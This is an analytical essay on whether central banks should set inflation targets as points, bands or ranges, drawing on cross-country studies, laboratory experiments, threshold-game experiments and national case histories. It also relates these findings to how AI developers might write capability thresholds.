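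The measure also puts ranges at a disadvantage. If a bank has a range of 1% to 3% and no preferred number inside it, a forecaster who predicts 2.5% expects the bank to succeed, yet Grosse-Steffen counts that forecast as off target. His result therefore partly shows that forecasters repeat a number when a central bank gives them one. But he also found that the average forecast was roughly half a percentage point further from the target or midpoint under pure ranges. That difference is large enough to matter, since it equals the distance from the middle of Australia's 2% to 3% range to its edge.

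### What happens when misses persist

Grosse-Steffen's stronger evidence against ranges comes from long periods of missed targets. For each country, he squared the monthly misses over the previous five years, kept their signs, and averaged them. A steady one-point overshoot scores about 1 and a steady two-point overshoot about 4, so large misses count disproportionately. He then estimated how forecasts change when this score worsens by one standard deviation. For undershooting, a one-standard-deviation change is about the same as going from no misses to five years of inflation 1.2 points below target.

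| Change in forecasts four years ahead, in percentage points | Pure range | Hybrid | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| After long undershooting, share of forecasts below target | +16 | +8 | −5 |
| After long overshooting, share of forecasts above target | +15 | +2 | −6 |

Under pure ranges, many more forecasters expect inflation to still be too low four years later after a long run of low inflation. Tolerance bands and emphasised midpoints reduce this effect, and point targets seem to prevent it. The negative figures for point targets are implausible, since five years of low inflation should not make forecasters less worried about low inflation. They probably reflect how few countries had both a pure point target and a long run of misses. The ordering of the three forms is more believable than the size of the gaps. No form was reliably better at keeping forecasts within 0.1 points of target during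 these periods, but the forms differed in how many forecasters moved to one side of the target.

Grosse-Steffen thinks forecasters see a range as a zone where the central bank responds less to inflation. Suppose a bank has a range of 1% to 3% and inflation has been 1.2% for years. If forecasters believe the bank will act only when inflation leaves the range, they have no reason to expect a return to 2%, and some will predict 1.2% even for the distant future. With a 2% point target, the same forecasters would expect the bank to keep trying to raise inflation.

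Some of Ehrmann's figures fit this interpretation. In advanced economies with ranges, forecasts rose by 0.33 points for each extra point of inflation when inflation was mostly inside the range, but by only 0.15 when it was often outside. Forecasters would respond this way if they thought the bank would let inflation drift inside the range and fight it outside. But the difference is not statistically significant, and in emerging economies the response weakened outside the interval under all three forms. Forecasters may also scatter across a range because nobody has told them which number to pick. Forecast data can't separate that explanation from a belief about how the bank will act, so researchers would have to ask forecasters what they expect the bank to do.

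### Why both studies can be right

Ehrmann found that ranges do best, while Grosse-Steffen found that they do worst. The results are compatible because the two economists measured different things at different forecast horizons. Suppose one country has a range of 1% to 3% and forecasters have settled on 2.6%, while another has a point target of 2% and forecasters have settled on 2%. Inflation then rises by two percentage points in both. If we use Ehrmann's estimates for all 20 economies and assume that long-term forecasts don't move, the forecasts would be as follows.

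| Forecast | Range of 1–3% | Point target of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, before the rise | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Next year, after the rise | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Six years ahead, before and after | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Ehrmann found that next-year inflation forecasts moved less under a range (0.4 points) than under a point target (0.9 points), which favors the range. Grosse-Steffen measured how far long-term forecasts were from the target, and there the point target did better. Forecasts under a point target were exactly on target, while those under a range were 0.6 points from the midpoint.

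In an earlier draft, Grosse-Steffen argued that the response of forecasts to news is a poor way to compare forms of target, because forecasts can stay the same after news and still be far from the target. In the final version he dropped that argument and called the two studies complementary, which seems fairer. Next year's expected inflation matters directly to a union or firm about to set wages or prices. Expectations for six years ahead matter less for this year's pay round, but they are better evidence of whether people trust the central bank, because today's shocks should have passed by then.

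Ehrmann found that point targets lost the most effectiveness when inflation was far from target, while Grosse-Steffen found that they remained the most effective at such times. The distinction between short-term and long-term expectations also explains this apparent conflict. A forecaster can think that a bank with a 2% target will miss it again next year and still expect inflation to return to 2% eventually.

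Banque de France's *Advantages of point targets and drawbacks of target ranges* (2022) accepts Ehrmann's estimates but notes that they don't show the level at which expectations settle. It concludes that ranges weaken anchoring, and cites this in support of the European Central Bank's choice of a 2% point target in July 2021. That conclusion follows if anchoring means that expectations stay close to the midpoint over several years. But for a central bank worried mainly about next year's wage negotiations, Ehrmann's evidence supports a range.

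### The inflation surge of 2021–23

Both datasets end in early 2020, just before the biggest rise in world inflation in decades. International Monetary Fund economists Patrick Imam and Tigran Poghosyan later compared 70 countries from 2019 to 2024. Econs reports that inflation rose by broadly similar amounts in countries with and without inflation targets. Central banks with targets raised interest rates more, and long-term expectations stayed generally stable in both groups.

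Imam and Poghosyan compared having an inflation target with not having one, so their results don't show whether points, bands or ranges work best. They do suggest that the choice matters little for long-term expectations. If those expectations stayed largely intact through the surge in countries with no inflation target, using a range instead of a point is unlikely to have been disastrous. The choice may matter more for short-term expectations, where Ehrmann found his largest differences.

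### Did the form of the target cause the difference?

Central banks and governments may choose the form of their targets according to how much people already trust the bank. Ehrmann cites work by Carare and Stone showing that countries with weak institutions tend to adopt less clear targets. A bank that cares more about steady output may also prefer a range. In either case, expectations could differ between countries with point targets and countries with ranges even if the form had no effect.

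Central banks also change the form of their targets over time. *Moving targets?* (2025), an article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, traces the targets of 26 central banks since 1990. Numerical targets have become stricter, shifting from ranges towards points, and the timing suggests that banks made this change as they grew more confident of hitting their targets. If a bank adopts a point once expectations are already steady, comparisons between countries will overstate the point's effect. After the 2008 crisis, some advanced economies moved towards points for the opposite reason, because inflation kept falling short and they feared that expectations would slip. Those cases would make point targets look less effective than they are. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

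*Moving targets?* documents that as central banks made their numerical targets more precise, many also gave themselves longer, vaguer deadlines for getting inflation back to target and put more weight on employment and output. A country that moves from "1% to 3% within two years" to "2% over the medium term" has a more precise target but a looser deadline. Neither Ehrmann nor Grosse-Steffen controls for the deadline, so their estimates may partly reflect it.

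Ehrmann's main check for pre-existing differences is to compare expectations before each country had a target. Forecasts were already less sensitive to inflation in the emerging economies that later chose ranges, where an extra percentage point of inflation raised next-year forecasts by 0.40 points, compared with 0.83 in those that later chose point targets. Their later advantage may therefore have nothing to do with the range. Advanced economies that later chose ranges started at 0.77, worse than the 0.55 for those that later chose point targets, but ended up with the lowest figure of all. Countries that start from an unusually bad position tend to improve anyway, but that would only explain why these countries caught up with the others, not why they overtook them. This is the best evidence that ranges themselves helped, although only four advanced economies began with one: Australia, Canada,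 the Czech Republic and New Zealand.

Grosse-Steffen gives each country its own baseline, which removes any difference that never changes, such as a national history of high inflation. This method can estimate the effect of a target's form only from countries that changed form. Australia had a range for the whole period, so its steady expectations might come from the range or from anything else about Australia. By his classification, only Colombia, the Czech Republic, New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand moved between a pure range and a target with a focal number during those years, and the Czech Republic did so after the first two surveys. Although the study covers 29 countries, its finding about ranges depends on about five, and could reflect whatever else was happening in them when they switched.

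The economists also disagree about which countries have ranges.

| Target | Castelnuovo and colleagues | Ehrmann | Grosse-Steffen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada since the mid-1990s | Midpoint of 1–3% | Range | Point with tolerance band |
| United Kingdom in 1996 | Range of 1–4% | Point | Point with tolerance band |
| Colombia in 2005 | Not covered | Point with tolerance band | Range |
| Philippines in 2005 | Not covered | Range | Point with tolerance band |

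Canada matters most because it accounts for 350 of the 1,200 months in which Ehrmann's advanced economies had a range. New Zealand, which Grosse-Steffen counts as a hybrid from 2012, adds another 98. Under Grosse-Steffen's labels, more than a third of those 1,200 months would therefore count as hybrid months. Ehrmann's robustness checks vary the months, the forecast horizon and the treatment of falling targets, but they don't reclassify Canada or New Zealand. Without that test, his finding that ranges outperform tolerance bands in advanced economies could depend on how he labelled two countries.

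## Laboratory experiments on bands and uncertain limits

Researchers can assign inflation targets at random in an experiment, but not when they compare countries. Economists have run such experiments with students forecasting inflation in a simulated economy and with households answering surveys. They have also run games in which a group must avoid a disaster without knowing the exact threshold that triggers it.

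The inflation experiments vary how a central bank announces a goal, and the disaster games vary how well people know where a danger lies. Both matter for AI thresholds, because a developer has to decide how to write a threshold, and nobody knows exactly what level of ability is dangerous.

### A range or a point in a simulated economy

Cornand and M'baye (2016), in *Band or Point Inflation Targeting?*, put 96 people, mostly engineering and business students in Lyon, into groups of six. Each group had its own economy, which ran for 60 periods. In every period the students forecast inflation for the next one, and a computer used their average forecast to work out current inflation. With the numbers that Cornand and M'baye chose, the model comes to roughly this:

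inflation = 0.4 + 0.92 × average forecast + 0.15 × last period's output gap + shock

The output gap is how far output is from its normal level. Inflation largely followed the students' forecasts. A perfect forecast earned 120 units, a forecast 1.5 points off earned 24, and a forecast 3 points off earned nothing. Students earned an average of about €15 for 45 minutes.

Half the groups saw a target range of 4% to 6%, and the others saw a 5% target with a tolerance band of one point either side. The computer set interest rates to aim at 5% in every group, so the range and the band differed only in how the target was announced. Cornand and M'baye also varied the size of the random shocks, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points in half the groups and 0.7 in the rest. Each combination had four groups.

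| | Range, small shocks | Point with band, small shocks | Range, large shocks | Point with band, large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 4.62% | 4.75% | 5.03% | 5.03% |
| Average output gap | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Standard deviation of inflation, lowest and highest group | 0.18–0.23 | 0.19–0.39 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Standard deviation of forecasts, lowest and highest group | 0.12–0.21 | 0.16–0.43 | 0.21–0.42 | 0.24–0.51 |

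The announcement made no detectable difference when shocks were large. With small shocks, inflation was lower and steadier under the range, while output stayed closer to normal under the point. Cornand and M'baye conclude that a central bank that mainly wants low and stable inflation should choose the range. But the bank in this economy was aiming for 5%, and inflation was slightly closer to that under the point. Every economy started with zero inflation, and groups with a point target reached 5% faster.

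Even that difference may be due to chance. Cornand and M'baye report a p-value of 0.0001 for inflation, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 experiments. A rank test comparing four groups with four others cannot give a p-value below about 0.03, so they must have counted periods as separate observations, although each period depends on the one before. Average inflation was 4.54%, 4.58%, 4.62% and 4.72% in the four range groups, and 4.37%, 4.80%, 4.85% and 4.99% in the four point groups. The same kind of test on these eight averages gives a p-value of about 0.34. The point group that averaged 4.37% also had by far the least stable inflation, which is much of the reason inflation looked steadier under ranges.

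A small effect is not surprising, since anyone who reads "4% to 6%" can work out the 5% midpoint. The explicit number may have helped when shocks were small. With small shocks, a rule based on past inflation fitted the forecasts of 21 of the 24 students given the range, compared with 16 of the 24 given the point. With large shocks, the counts were 18 and 19.

The students also had no reason to doubt the bank's commitment, because a computer set the interest rate by a fixed formula. Average inflation stayed between 4% and 6% from the fifth period on, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long runs of misses after which Grosse-Steffen found the largest differences between targets. The published version, *Band or point inflation targeting?* (Cornand and M'baye, 2018), limits the small-shock result to uncorrelated shocks, where one period's shock does not help predict the next,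 but a real energy shock can last for months.

### Telling households about the band

Kostyshyna and Petersen (2024) surveyed 5,082 Canadian households in April and May 2020 for *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*. On average, these households expected 7.9% inflation over the next year and thought the Bank of Canada was aiming for 6.7%, when its target was 2%. Kostyshyna and Petersen told one random group of 635 that the target was 2%, told another 635 that it was "2% with a range between 1% and 3%", and told a control group nothing. Then they asked everyone again.

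| | Told 2% | Told 2% with a range of 1–3% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected inflation compared with control group, in points | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Share expecting exactly 2%, before and after | 10% → 23% | 10% → 23% |
| Share expecting 1% to 3%, before and after | 26% → 42% | 25% → 44% |
| Change compared with control group six months later, in points | −0.04 | −0.12 |

Mentioning the band did no harm and may have helped a little. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted in the earlier *Communicating Inflation Uncertainty and Household Expectations* (2023) that a single number would be easier to focus on and work better. Six months after the experiment, neither group's expectations differed reliably from those of the control group.

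Kostyshyna and Petersen made the same comparison with the Bank of Canada's inflation forecast, and here the effect of the single number lasted longer. After six months, households that heard only "around 2%" still expected inflation to be 0.56 percentage points lower than the control group did. For households also told that there was a 90% chance of inflation between 1.4% and 2.6%, the difference was 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. When they combined targets and forecasts, they found that after six months ranges had raised the expectations of the least educated people by about one point and lowered those of more educated people by about 1.2 points.

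Every range the households heard had a number in the middle, so the study compares a point with a tolerance band and doesn't test pure ranges. The households were also so badly informed that what they mainly learned from either message was that inflation was low. Professional forecasters already know that, so the band might affect them differently.

Explaining a target may matter more than giving it a band. Ehrmann and Georgarakos (2023) found that telling euro-area consumers about the inflation target made them think price stability more likely, especially if the message explained what monetary policy does. Nghiem ran an experiment with 4,000 German households in early 2023, when inflation was high. Information about the target improved the anchoring of inflation expectations when it came with a statement by the president of the European Central Bank, though inflation projections worked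 best.

Household answers are a rough measure. In a New Zealand experiment with 800 people, *Framing effects in inflation expectation surveys* (2026), those who could write any number gave one-year expectations 2.9 points higher than those who chose from preset ranges. That is almost thirty times the gap between the two Canadian groups. Kostyshyna and Petersen asked both groups the same questions, so their comparison is fair, and they also had records of the households' purchases. Over the next three months, households that had heard any of the messages with ranges spent about 4% more than those that had heard single numbers.

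### A disaster at an uncertain point

In all these experiments the central bank knew what it was aiming for. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied people who face a shared danger and may not know where it begins. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

The 400 players were students in Magdeburg who played in groups of ten. Each player received ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1, and could keep them for cash or put them in a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player in the group €0.05, whoever had contributed it. If the final pool was below a threshold, each player lost €15. Contributing chips represented cutting emissions, and losing the €15 represented a climate catastrophe. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. All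 players then contributed once, at the same time.

With a threshold of 150 chips, a fair share is 15. If everyone contributes that much, each player ends with €12.50. If nobody contributes, each loses €4, which is taken from a €20 payment for taking part.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player contributed far less than promised. When Barrett and Dannenberg kept the threshold at 150 but made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it. When they set the threshold at an unknown point between 100 and 200, nine groups contributed too little to have any chance of reaching it, and the tenth had a 7% chance and failed. With both the threshold and the loss uncertain, seven groups had no chance, and the other three had chances between 9% and 20% but also failed.

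### How wide the interval can be

The reason is how much one more chip is worth to the person who contributes it. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its owner, so the net cost is €0.95. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, that chip saves its owner €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that interval lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its owner. Each player therefore does better by keeping the chip, although the group would gain if everyone contributed all 20.

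More generally, if the interval is *w* chips wide, the chip is worth 15/*w* euros to its owner. That exceeds €0.95 when *w* is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 300 more students, using three narrower intervals. The first and last rows of the table come from the 2012 experiment.

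| Threshold | Value of a chip to its owner | Total needed to be safe | Average total | Groups certain to be safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

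As the theory predicts, cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds was 20 chips wide rather than 10. With a threshold between 145 and 155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of being safe. With a threshold between 140 and 160, the group that contributed the most gave 139 chips, one too few to have any chance.

The exact dividing line applies only to this game, because it depends on how much players stand to lose. If they stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 to 31.6, and groups facing a threshold between 135 and 165 should be able to succeed, though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test that. They point out that in earlier threshold experiments, contributions fell only when uncertainty grew very large. Those experiments typically had groups of five, who played several rounds and could not communicate.

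A precise goal did not make up for an uncertain threshold. When the threshold was somewhere between 140 and 160, 69% of players proposed a group total of exactly 160, which would have made everyone safe. 64% pledged their fair share of 16 chips, but only 33% contributed 16. When the threshold is known, the danger itself deters cheating. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

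### Rivals who must all hold back

The inflation experiments provide little evidence about whether rival AI developers would keep a shared limit, because they leave out the temptation to break a promise while others keep theirs. Students in Lyon earned more by forecasting what the others forecast, and Canadian households lost nothing by believing the central bank. Such experiments can still show whether a particular wording leads people to expect the same thing.

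The threshold games centre on that temptation. If nobody knows precisely where the danger begins, each developer can reason that its own restraint will hardly change the outcome. The games suggest that developers could then agree on an exact limit, sincerely think it wise, and still exceed it. Better tests of AI models would help, but perhaps only after they had greatly narrowed the uncertainty. In the games, narrowing the interval from 100–200 to 135–165 raised average contributions by almost half, but no group averted disaster. For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that do not depend on where the danger lies, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Such penalties need a clear limit to enforce, so an exact AI threshold could help enforcement even if the location of the danger remained uncertain.

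The game may make restraint look easier than it would be for AI developers. Players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little, whereas one careless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. The players also knew the interval and the odds from a computerised spinning wheel, but no one can give developers such an interval for dangerous AI ability. On the other hand, developers can watch and respond to one another for years, while the players each made one decision, all at the same time.

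Students playing for €15 also can't show how often companies would succeed. The €20 payment meant that no player could lose their own money, and none had investors, employees or a government to answer to. Raising the stakes wouldn't settle the matter, because a company that holds back may give up billions, and in the theory the loss relative to the cost of restraint is what counts. The difference between known and unknown thresholds is more reliable than the success rates, because the same kind of student faced the same costs in both conditions.

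## Countries that changed their target, and what followed

Players in the threshold games could not move the threshold once a game had begun, but governments and central banks can change an inflation target at any time, much as AI developers can change their own thresholds. Changing the target while inflation is off target may make people wonder how long the new one will last.

Countries have revised their inflation targets, but Borio observed in 2024 that no country that had adopted inflation targeting had abandoned it or expressed regret. Each revision is a single case in which several things changed at once, so it can't replace the panel estimates. But it does show who changed the target, why, and whether expectations followed.

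### New Zealand moves its range up

New Zealand's first target range, 0% to 2%, began as an improvised answer. When inflation fell below 10% in 1988, a journalist asked the finance minister, Roger Douglas, if he was satisfied. According to Moss's *Why central banks should overhaul inflation targets instead of ditching them*, Douglas replied that inflation should be zero, or between zero and 2%. Don Brash, who became governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand soon afterwards, recalls that most of its staff "thought this was nuts".

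The range became official in 1990, in a contract between the minister and the governor. The law let the government dismiss a governor who performed inadequately. Brash was surprised that the contract named him and not the bank, and the minister responsible for the law told him that the government couldn't fire the whole bank, "But we sure as hell can fire you!" *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) recounts this exchange and how the contract changed. The two sides renegotiate it whenever a governor takes office or is reappointed. By 2018 they had signed 13 versions, three of which changed the target itself.

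| Year | Target | Midpoint | Long-run expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0–2% | 1% | |
| 1996 | 0–3% | 1.5% | Rose afterwards, but by an amount that could be chance |
| 2002 | 1–3% | 2% | Rose immediately |
| 2012 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | 2% | Had been near the top of the range for most of the period since 1990 |

Inflation was inside the first range from 1991 until June 1995, when bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices and pushed inflation to 2.2%. For the next few years it stayed at or slightly above the top of the range. The contract allowed for misses caused by shocks outside the bank's control, but the bank had to calculate and publish how much each shock had added to inflation. The bank found it increasingly hard to decide what to leave out, and it knew that critics could accuse it of choosing the exclusions that put inflation back on target.

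New Zealand's new coalition government widened the inflation target range to 0–3% in 1996. The Reserve Bank had already concluded that it could keep inflation within the previous, narrower range only by causing excessive swings in output, and it did not expect the change to harm its credibility. In 2002 the government raised the floor to 1%, after politicians and industry groups complained that a low target was holding back growth. The bank had found no clear evidence that growth would differ between inflation of 1.5% and 2%.

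Lewis and McDermott (2016), in *New Zealand's experience with changing its inflation target*, studied how inflation expectations responded to the changes. They fitted a smooth curve through several surveys to estimate expected inflation at every horizon, including the long run. Long-run expectations moved as soon as the numbers in the target changed. The effect was clear in 2002, but the rise after 1996 was not statistically significant.

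If a government raises the midpoint of its target by half a point and everyone believes it, expectations should rise by half a point, so a rise in expectations after a rise in the target is not a loss of credibility. The midpoint rose by half a point in both 1996 and 2002, but the ceiling rose only in 1996. If people had expected inflation to be at the ceiling, the 1996 change should have had the larger effect and the 2002 change none. The estimates show the opposite pattern, although the 1996 figure is too uncertain to prove much. The 2002 contract also came with a new governor and replaced a target for annual inflation with one for average inflation "over the medium term", so the higher floor may not explain the whole rise.

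Expectations stayed near the top of the range, which was a worrying sign for credibility. People may have misread the range as permission for inflation to sit anywhere inside it, but they may also have read the bank correctly. The bank aimed to get inflation "comfortably within the target band" in the second half of a three-year period, which is a weaker aim than returning it to the middle. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice how strong demand was in 1992–93, and again in the 2000s. Given this record, a forecast of 2.8% was reasonable.

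Longer-term inflation expectations did stay inside the range in one severe test. In 2008 oil prices pushed inflation well above 3%, and the bank still cut its interest rate by 5.75 points over the following year because of the global financial crisis.

In 2012, New Zealand's government and central bank added a focus on 2%, the midpoint of the target range, to bring inflation expectations down from the top of the range. Inflation then stayed low in New Zealand, as in many other countries. Expectations would probably have fallen under the old wording too, so the episode is weak evidence for specifying a midpoint.

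### South Africa lowers its target

South Africa had a target range of 3% to 6%, and its Reserve Bank had long aimed for the 4.5% midpoint. In late July 2025 the bank announced that it would aim for 3%, the bottom of the range. On 12 November the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, made the change official. National Treasury's *Treasury and South African Reserve Bank announce new inflation target* gives the new target as 3%, with a tolerance band of one percentage point to accommodate unexpected shocks.

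Before the July announcement, South African analysts, business people and trade union officials expected inflation to average 4.4% over the next five years. That was almost exactly the old midpoint, so their expectations had not drifted to the top of the range as New Zealand's had. Business Day (2025) reported that the figure fell to 4.2% in the next survey, the lowest on record. *Inflation expectations drop to 25-year low after SARB target revision* (Opperman, 2025) reports that it fell by about another half point in the following survey, which ran from 17 November to 4 December, just after the official change.

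That leaves five-year expectations at about 3.7%. They fell quickly, covering roughly half the distance from 4.4% to 3% in two surveys. But they are now 0.7 points above the target, whereas before July they were 0.1 points below the old midpoint. Measured by closeness to the target, anchoring got worse, even though expectations moved in the direction the bank wanted. This will happen whenever a bank changes its target by more than people immediately believe. Smile FM's *South Africa officially adopts lower 3% inflation target* notes that the government is phasing in the new target over two years, so the gap was partly intended.

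Expectations did not move equally across the groups surveyed. Reuters' *New 3% Inflation Target Begins To Shift Expectations In South African Economy* (2025) puts the analysts' forecast for 2027 at 3.4%, against an average of 3.7% across all groups. Business people, who set prices, expected higher inflation. Many had not taken in the announcement. Reid, Foresto and Mosoma's *BER special question* found that 48% of firms correctly named 3% as the target, and most of these said they knew it from the minister. Another 38% put the target somewhere between 3% and 4.5%, tending to reason from the state of the economy. Firms like these may not expect 3% inflation until they have seen it for a while.

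It is hard to say how much of the fall in expectations came from the new target. Inflation had been close to 3% for much of 2025, which would have lowered expectations anyway. The government also changed the target's level and form at the same time, so the episode cannot show whether a point with a band works better than a range.

The survey also closed before the Iran war raised energy prices in 2026, so it shows how people responded to a lower target when inflation was already low, which is the easy case. In a 2026 working paper for the Reserve Bank, Foresto, Reid and colleagues still say the bank needs to lower expectations to 3%. They add that managing expectations matters most when inflation is far from the target or the target has just changed.

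### Sweden and the euro area

Sweden offers a cleaner comparison of a point target with and without a band, because its central bank, the Riksbank, kept the target at 2% throughout. The Riksbank began with a tolerance band of one percentage point either side and dropped it in 2010, saying that people already understood that inflation would often miss 2%. In 2017 it brought back an interval of 1% to 3%, which it called a variation band, and stressed that it would still aim for 2%.

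But the years without a band were also years of unusually low inflation across Europe, and in 2017 the Riksbank switched to a different price index. It is more informative that the Riksbank reintroduced the band when inflation was back at about 2%, so nobody could easily accuse it of redefining a miss as a success.

In July 2021, after years of inflation mostly well below its target, the European Central Bank changed the target. It had aimed for inflation "below, but close to" 2%. Many people took 2% to be a ceiling, so they had reason to think the bank would worry less about 1% inflation than about 3%. Under the new symmetric 2% target, the bank considers inflation that is too low as undesirable as inflation that is too high.

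This change made the bank's recent record look worse, because 1% inflation misses a target of 2% by more than it misses a target of "close to" 2%. The bank was asking more of itself, so the change did not look like an excuse. It is almost impossible to tell whether the change raised inflation expectations, because euro-area inflation was far above 2% within months and passed 10% in October 2022.

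Borio, who wants central banks to tolerate inflation moderately below target, questions whether they should have pushed so hard to raise it after 2008. When inflation is low, most price changes come from particular industries rather than the whole economy, so interest rates have little effect on them. Banks pushed anyway, partly because they feared that inflation expectations would fall. On this view, a point target can have drawbacks even when the misses are small, because the bank feels obliged to correct them.

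### The British open letter

A central bank with a point target will miss it most of the time, so it matters what the bank has to do after a miss. In the United Kingdom, the government sets the target, currently 2%. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England must send an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister. The letter must explain why inflation has moved away from the target and what the Bank is doing to bring it back, according to the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026).

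The UK government also requires the letter to give the outlook for inflation. The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the rate-setting committee's next meeting, which gives the committee time to decide on a strategy and weigh the trade-offs. If inflation is still more than a percentage point from the target after three months, the governor must write again.

The letter requirement creates something like a tolerance band from 1% to 3%, but the Bank of England still has to aim for 2% within it. The governor owes no letter when inflation is 2.9%, and has the same duty to write at 3.1% as at 11%.

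Inflation did reach 11%. It passed 3% in August 2021 and peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the Chancellor about every three months. Over the same period the Bank raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25%. It would be generous to credit the letters with that. The Federal Reserve raised rates by a similar amount and owed nobody a letter. The letters plainly did not prevent the miss either, and Bailey kept his job. (So did Brash in New Zealand when inflation went over the limit in 1995, although the law there allowed his dismissal.)

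The open letter is therefore a mild penalty. In models that treat bands as contracts, a bank stays honest because the penalty for leaving the band is heavy, but a governor who has already written ten letters probably doesn't dread writing another. The letter is more useful as a record. When inflation misses the target by more than a point, the Bank has to publish its reasons and an outlook for inflation that outsiders can check later.

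In April 2026, for example, Bailey wrote to the Chancellor to explain why inflation had risen to 3.3% in March. In her reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), she acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third because of energy costs from the Iran war. Anyone can now compare those figures with what happened. The governor had also written in September 2025, when inflation was 3.8%, and in December, when it was 3.2%. Someone who reads all three letters can reasonably ask whether each miss was a separate case of bad luck.

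Britain's 2003 change also shows that a lower number need not mean a stricter target. The government cut the target from 2.5% to 2%, but it also switched to a price index that usually gave lower readings. Anyone comparing only the two numbers would have wrongly concluded that the Bank of England's task had become harder.

### The American argument over 2%

The United States has no equivalent of the open letter, and its inflation has been above the 2% target for close to six years. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, estimated that inflation had been about 3.6% in August, or 3.2% excluding food and energy (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). In October the Federal Reserve left the rate unchanged and repeated that it would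 return inflation to 2%.

Doubts about the 2% target predate its publication. Paul Volcker, who brought down the high inflation of the early 1980s as Federal Reserve chairman, thought it was a fantasy that anyone could identify the right rate so precisely. His successor, Alan Greenspan, feared that a public target would limit his discretion. By the mid-1990s the committee that sets interest rates had privately settled on 2%, and Moss writes that its members were sworn to secrecy.

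In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived Volcker's complaint, calling "decimal point certainty" absurd. Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Room for a Future Revamp of the Fed’s 2% Target* (2025) reports that he suggested replacing the 2% target with a range of 1.5% to 2.5%, or 1% to 3%, but wanted to discuss this only after inflation had returned to 2%. He explained that if a central bank changes its target while inflation is above it, people will conclude that "you will always fudge upward". MNI's *FED*, a note for financial traders, quotes this remark at greater length.

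Warsh also puts meeting the target before revisiting it. In June 2026 he set up five task forces to review how the Federal Reserve works, including one on inflation. The inflation group's members include the economists Greg Mankiw and Thomas Sargent (Reuters, *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review*, 2026). A reporter asked Warsh whether the group would consider if a 2% point target was too strict. He said that the question was outside the review, and that he saw no reason to revisit the target until the Federal Reserve had shown it could deliver it (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026).

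Others oppose adopting a range at any time. The Daily Economy's *Should the Fed Abandon Its 2 Percent Target for an Inflation Range?* grants that a range may have technical advantages but argues that it would blur accountability. New Zealand's experience gives this some support, since a central bank that only has to keep inflation somewhere inside a range has little reason to bring it down from the top.

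The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman wants the Federal Reserve to raise its inflation target from 2% to 3% now. He argues that military spending, tariffs and investment in AI have made 3% more realistic, and that the Fed will cause a recession if it keeps raising rates to reach 2%. The table shows that the August figure would have missed the target under any of these proposals.

| Target | How far total inflation (3.6%) would have to fall | How far inflation without food and energy (3.2%) would have to fall |
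|---|---|---|
| 2%, as now | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Range of 1.5–2.5% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Range of 1–3% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last two rows are the same because a central bank that is content to stop at the edge of its range can treat 1–3% as a 3% target. If inflation fell to 2%, however, only the 3% target would require the bank to push it back up.

### Changing a target while missing it

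Ackman ended his post by asking people to tell him why he was wrong. Beckworth (2026) replied on 4 December in *Time to Give Up on the 2% Inflation Target?*. Beckworth asks why anyone would take 3% seriously if the Federal Reserve can drop 2% when it becomes inconvenient, and argues that large government deficits would make 4% or 5% tempting next.

Suppose the Federal Reserve announced a 3% inflation target, and people thought each new target had a one-in-three chance of later going up by another point. On average, they should then expect the target to end up at 3.5%, half a point above the one announced. Those expectations would make the Federal Reserve's task harder in practice, even though a higher target looks easier to meet.

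Beckworth also doubts that a higher target would be popular. He cites research suggesting that people start to notice inflation when it reaches about 3% to 4%, so a 3% target would put normal inflation at the bottom of that range.

One argument for changing a target is that a central bank also loses credibility if it keeps a target it cannot hit. If the Federal Reserve kept promising 2% inflation and delivering 3%, people would eventually plan for 3% anyway, and they would at least believe a 3% target. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand came to a similar view of its first target range in the 1990s.

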